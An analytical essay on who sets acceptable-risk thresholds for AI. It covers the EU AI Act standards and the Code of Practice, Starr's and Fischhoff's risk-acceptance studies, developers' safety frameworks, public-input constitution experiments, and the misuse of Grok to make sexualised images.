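Most of the work was still unfinished in late 2026. A fact sheet on the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité lists the standards on risk management and on trustworthiness as under development. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) cites the missing standards as one reason legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The date for stand-alone systems moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and the date for systems built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

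CEN and CENELEC (2025) introduced an exceptional shortcut. If the national bodies approve a draft in the first vote, the organisations can skip the second, publish the draft and leave comments for the next version. Companies get the standard sooner, but a serious flaw that an expert finds during the first vote may remain in the published text. The shortcut still requires majority approval while reducing the effort to reconcile arguments, which is the part of the process most likely to improve the text.

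### A code that developers helped to write

The standards for high-risk systems don't cover the general-purpose models behind chatbots. The Commission organised a separate code for these models, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Thirteen independent experts wrote it over about ten months. Roughly a thousand people from companies, universities and civil society could comment on successive drafts. Model developers also had separate workshops with the experts, which campaigners criticised as privileged access.

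The Code was written through consultation rather than consensus in ISO/IEC's sense, because the experts decided what went into the text and the participants didn't vote on it. Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the Commission endorsed the Code. The Code's authority comes mainly from that endorsement and from the Act, which lets developers use an approved code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available.

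The safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Signatories must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. They must also look for other risks on a similar scale. For each risk, they define measurable tiers, including at least one that their model hasn't reached, and explain how they decide whether the risk is acceptable. They must leave a safety margin, and they may not go ahead if they judge the risk unacceptable.

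So the Code specifies which questions a developer must answer but lets the developer propose the thresholds. CEN and CENELEC's draft standard for high-risk systems, *AI Risk Management* (2026), takes a similar approach. It requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". This may be a problem when the Commission reviews the draft, since under the Commission's checklist a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices.

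The draft gives providers some help by telling them to take account of the "state of the art", which it defines partly through the findings of science and experience. A note adds that the state of the art embodies what people currently and generally accept as good practice. A provider that relied on the findings would have to produce findings that support its threshold, but one that relied only on the note could defend its threshold by pointing to other providers, who could point back. George Cobb described the same circular reasoning in the teaching of the 0.05 significance level.

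### Inferring acceptable risk from what people put up with

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr proposed to infer such thresholds from people's behaviour instead of simply asserting them. He assumed that society had reached a reasonable balance between the risks and benefits of familiar technologies by trial and error. He then estimated deaths per hour of exposure for activities such as flying, driving and hunting, and compared them with the monetary value of each activity's benefits.

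Starr concluded that people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones with the same benefit. He also found that the acceptable risk R rises with about the cube of the benefit B,

R ∝ B³,

so that a technology with twice the benefit could be eight times as dangerous.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues objected that people may tolerate a risk without finding it acceptable. They may not know about the risk, or may be unable to afford a safer alternative. If a worker drives an old car with bad brakes because he needs to get to his job, that doesn't show that bad brakes are acceptable.

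*How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978) asked 76 people, recruited through the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and judge how risky each ought to be. They generally thought that current risks were too high. The risks they believed they faced had little systematic relation to the benefits, but the risks they would accept rose with the benefits. Starr may therefore have been right that people are willing to trade safety for benefits, but wrong to infer from existing risks which trade-offs they endorse.

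The survey has weaknesses too. Its participants were few and unrepresentative, and some may have misjudged how dangerous the activities were. It asked people what they would agree to instead of looking at what they put up with. Their answers are a better guide to their values, but still depend on what they know.

Even by Starr's argument, the fact that hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots would do little to show that the risks are acceptable. If a chatbot helps someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims will never have chosen to run that risk, and by Starr's figures the standard would then have to be about a thousand times stricter than the one for users.

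Regulators in other industries have nevertheless set numerical limits. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats an industrial accident that kills 50 people or more as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. The regulator distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable", as Fischhoff and colleagues wanted. But it used a method close to Starr's, deriving the limit partly from the risk that people had been prepared to live with around the industrial plants on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary.

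At a limit of one in 5,000 a year, an accident that kills 50 people has an expected toll of 0.01 deaths a year. The same expected toll for an accident that kills 1,000 people would give a limit of one in 100,000 a year. Many people would want a stricter limit, because a large disaster does damage beyond the deaths themselves. Estimates of the annual chance that an AI model will cause a disaster are not yet accurate enough to compare with such a limit.

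### The thresholds developers set for themselves

AI companies mostly set thresholds for what a model can do (capability thresholds) rather than for how likely it is to cause harm (risk thresholds). *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies first decide how much risk they would accept and use that to choose their capability thresholds. These would then guide everyday decisions, since people can measure capabilities more reliably than risk.

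The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. In each area, a model is rated "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier and "Critical" if it could open up new routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

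OpenAI gives reasons for choosing these areas. For example, the harm must be plausible, measurable and severe, and it must be one that wouldn't exist without AI. Critics can dispute each reason separately. But OpenAI doesn't say how low the probability of killing thousands of people must be, or explain why the damage must reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, no longer promises a pause when Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, and relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

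Such clauses have a respectable defence. If attackers can already get the same help from a rival's model, a company that withholds its own prevents little harm and loses customers. But the rival's model does not make the company's own any less dangerous. If every developer adjusts to the least careful one, the industry can arrive at a level of risk that none of them would have chosen. Inferring later from the industry's behaviour that this level was acceptable would repeat Starr's mistake.

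Governments have mostly let AI companies set the thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies promised Britain and South Korea that they would define these thresholds. The table shows how four related documents divide the decision. They include the AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025).

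| Document | What its drafters settled | What they left to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's voluntary framework | How to organise risk management | How much risk to tolerate |
| California's law | What counts as a catastrophe: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The thresholds for deciding whether a model could cause one |
| The EU's Code of Practice | Four risks that developers must always examine | The tiers for each risk and the reasons for them |
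| CEN and CENELEC's draft standard | The steps for assessing and reducing risk | The acceptable level of what remains |

California's legislators set the threshold for a disaster at more than 50 casualties, while OpenAI sets it at thousands. The legislators' threshold has a better claim to legitimacy because they were elected and OpenAI's managers were not, but that doesn't show that 50 is the right number. Both thresholds concern only how severe a harm is, and neither the legislators nor OpenAI settle how unlikely a disaster has to be for the risk to be acceptable.

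A company that justifies its own threshold seems to be assessing itself, but outsiders can examine its reasons, which they can't do with a bare agreement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026. Officials who have a company's written reasons can ask whether the incidents fit them. But unless officials have their own view of how much risk is too much, they can only check that the company has kept to a limit it chose.

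### An experiment with public input

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried drawing criteria for a chatbot from the public. Anthropic already trained its models with a "constitution", a list of principles written by its employees, which a model used to criticise and revise its own answers. In the experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, about a thousand Americans wrote their own principles and voted on one another's.

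They used Polis, an online platform that sorts participants into groups with similar voting patterns. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed irrelevant and duplicate statements and looked for those with support in every group. Polis measures this by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement. For two groups, the score is

p₁ × p₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group's voters who agree, with a small adjustment for groups that cast few votes.

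Suppose one group has 800 members and the other 200. If 95% of the large group and 20% of the small one support a statement, 80% of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.19. A statement that 75% of each group supports has less support overall but scores 0.56. The method therefore prevents a large group from outvoting a small one. It also leaves out most of the questions on which the groups disagree, so the resulting list gives little guidance on them.

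About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and more often described good behaviour instead of prohibiting bad. The researchers trained one model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them similarly helpful and harmless. On a test for social stereotypes, the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine categories, which include age, disability and race.

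The vote gives the public's constitution only a limited claim to legitimacy, because the participants were all American, nobody had authorised them to act for other users, and the researchers chose how to turn their statements into principles. The bias test is evidence that the constitution is sound, which even a fair vote could not have guaranteed. But the test compared only one pair of models, so differences in wording might explain the result as well as differences in values could.

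OpenAI followed in 2025 with a project it called collective alignment. About a thousand people from several countries ranked possible answers from a model and explained their choices, and OpenAI compared their preferences with its written rules for its models' behaviour. It changed some of the rules and declined to adopt other suggestions. Both companies treated the public's views as advice and kept the final decision. Neither project asked people how large a chance of catastrophe they would accept, though the companies' own documents give the least guidance on that question.

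### The case for putting legitimacy first

Arguably, a safety standard chiefly needs legitimacy. Engineers know more than other people about what a model can do, but they can't work out from this how much danger to impose on everyone else. Estlund's reply to the expert, "what makes you boss?", is particularly apt when the expert's company profits from the risk. Even with perfect information, people would disagree about how much safety to give up for better medicine or cheaper software. Somebody has to decide, and those who lose need a reason to comply even if they still disagree.

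Companies also need to know the rules before they build a product, and they can't plan around a rule that changes whenever an expert changes his mind. The AI Act's Advisory Forum reflects this concern with fair procedure. Uuk reports that the Forum's members elected two co-chairs, one to represent commercial views and the other to represent non-commercial ones.

This argument is strong for thresholds. If one in 5,000 and one in 10,000 are both defensible limits, people can settle on one by a fair decision, as they can with pass marks. The argument is much weaker for the criteria and tests the thresholds apply to. If a test for dangerous biological knowledge fails to detect it, choosing the test by a fair vote doesn't make the model any less useful to a terrorist. The public may also be entitled to more than a say in the decision. Someone who agreed to a one in 10,000 risk has a complaint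 if poor tests exposed her to a risk of one in 100.

### A harm outside the agreed rules

A safety standard can be adopted legitimately and still miss a harm, as fake intimate images show. The European Parliament passed the AI Act in 2024 by 523 votes to 46, after years of public debate. The Act banned certain uses of AI, but it did not ban making sexual images of real people without their consent. For fake images in general, it mainly required disclosure that they were artificial. Disclosure makes sense if the harm is deception, but a woman whose colleagues are passing round a fake nude picture of her suffers even if the picture is clearly labelled.

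Around the end of 2025, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to turn photographs of real women, and some of children, into sexualised pictures, which they posted online. xAI had signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, but none of the four risks that signatories must always examine covers such pictures. The Code also requires developers to look for other large-scale risks, but it left xAI to judge whether the pictures posed such a risk.

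The new risk management standard would also have been of limited help. Providers following CEN and CENELEC's draft would have to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, including deliberate misuse, and anyone who asked how people might abuse an image editor would soon have thought of this. A standard that makes developers search for harms can therefore catch some that its authors never listed. But only providers of high-risk systems have a legal reason to follow the draft, and a general image editor is usually not high-risk.

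Legislators then amended the Act. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) dates the amendment's entry into force to 27 July 2026. According to Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light*, the ban on systems that make such images, or child sexual abuse material, applies from 2 December 2026. It covers systems intended for this purpose. It also covers systems for which this is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, if the provider lacks reasonable technical safeguards to prevent it and correct reported misuse.

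The Act's accepted amendment procedure mattered because it let legislators bind every company, including those that disagreed, and kept companies from dismissing the ban as one critic's opinion. But the procedure took most of a year, and it didn't reveal the gap in the rules. The victims' complaint was already correct in January, when the agreed rules still treated the problem mainly as one of labelling.

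The amended law again leaves a threshold open, because someone has to decide which safeguards are reasonable. Testers can measure how often a safeguard fails by asking an image editor for forbidden pictures of consenting adults, and a committee's vote can't change that rate. But testing can't settle whether one failure in a thousand attempts is acceptable, and the women in the photographs have at least as good a claim to be consulted on that as the company that sells the editor.
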